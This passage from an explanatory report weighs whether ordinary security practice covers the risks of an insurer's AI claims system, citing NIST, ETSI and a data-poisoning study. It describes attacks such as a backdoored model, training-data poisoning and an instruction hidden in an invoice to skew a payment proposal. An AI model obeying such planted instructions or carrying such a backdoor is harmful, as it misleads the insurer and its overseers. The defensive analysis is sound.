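The insurer doesn't have to repeat every test each time the system changes. A new model calls for another swap test and rollback, while a new price-list supplier calls for more marked records. A new screen for handlers could change their detection rate, so the insurer should send them known-bad proposals again. The board should see the date of each test beside its result, along with any changes to the system since then.

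### Whether ordinary security practice is enough

Security specialists disagree about how much of this risk is new. Some think ordinary practice, applied well, covers most of it, while others think AI leaves a gap that ordinary practice can't close.

The recorded incidents, such as the fake OpenAI page and the attack on Amazon Q, mostly support the first view. The survey by Grosse and colleagues also supports it, because access controls can often stop attackers who need unusual access.

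NIST's outline offers some further evidence. It works through 11 example controls for AI systems, all already in NIST's general catalogue. NIST plans to add explanatory discussion to all 11 and to adjust a setting that organisations choose in one of them, but it doesn't plan to change the basic requirement of any. These are only illustrations, and NIST has asked for suggestions of new controls that the catalogue lacks. Still, least privilege and monitoring seem to need explanation for AI more than replacement.

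ETSI (2026) took the other view when it released its baseline standard, saying that AI poses a security challenge that traditional software did not. The best evidence for a gap comes from attacks that break no ordinary rule. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to create a backdoor, and a stranger could publish that many without breaking into anything. A claimant can also hide instructions in an invoice that the insurer has asked for.

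One way to compare the two views is to assume that every ordinary control works perfectly and see what an attacker could still do to the insurer:

| Attack | What remains if ordinary controls work perfectly |
|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen login to edit past claims | Little, because the login fails or the log exposes the change |
| A developer opens a fake model that contains malware | Little, because the malware runs on an isolated machine with no passwords |
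| The genuine publisher's model contains a backdoor | The backdoor, because the signature is valid and the file is unchanged |
| A claimant hides an instruction in an invoice | A bad proposal, worth at most $2,000 |
| A fraudulent claim that the insurer once paid is in the training data | The false lesson, because the record is authentic |

The draft standard for Article 15 and NIST's outline treat conventional and AI-specific cybersecurity as separate but complementary. According to DIN, the draft standard covers cybersecurity specific to AI systems "and not conventional cybersecurity". NIST assumes that an organisation has put its standard set of controls for moderate-risk systems in place before it adds an overlay.

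Much of the disagreement arises because one side counts known incidents, a large share of which ordinary practice would have stopped, while the other counts possible attacks, including several that it can't stop. The known incidents are better evidence of what attackers do now, but they probably undercount poisoning, so the case for a gap in ordinary practice is stronger than the number of confirmed attacks suggests. Nobody can yet say how often attackers exploit that gap.

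How much the gap can cost depends on what the organisation lets the model do. With the $2,000 ceiling, an undetected backdoor can cost the insurer at most $2,000 per claim. If the insurer raised the ceiling to $50,000 to save its handlers time, the same backdoor could cost up to 25 times as much per claim, even if every password, signature and log worked as before.
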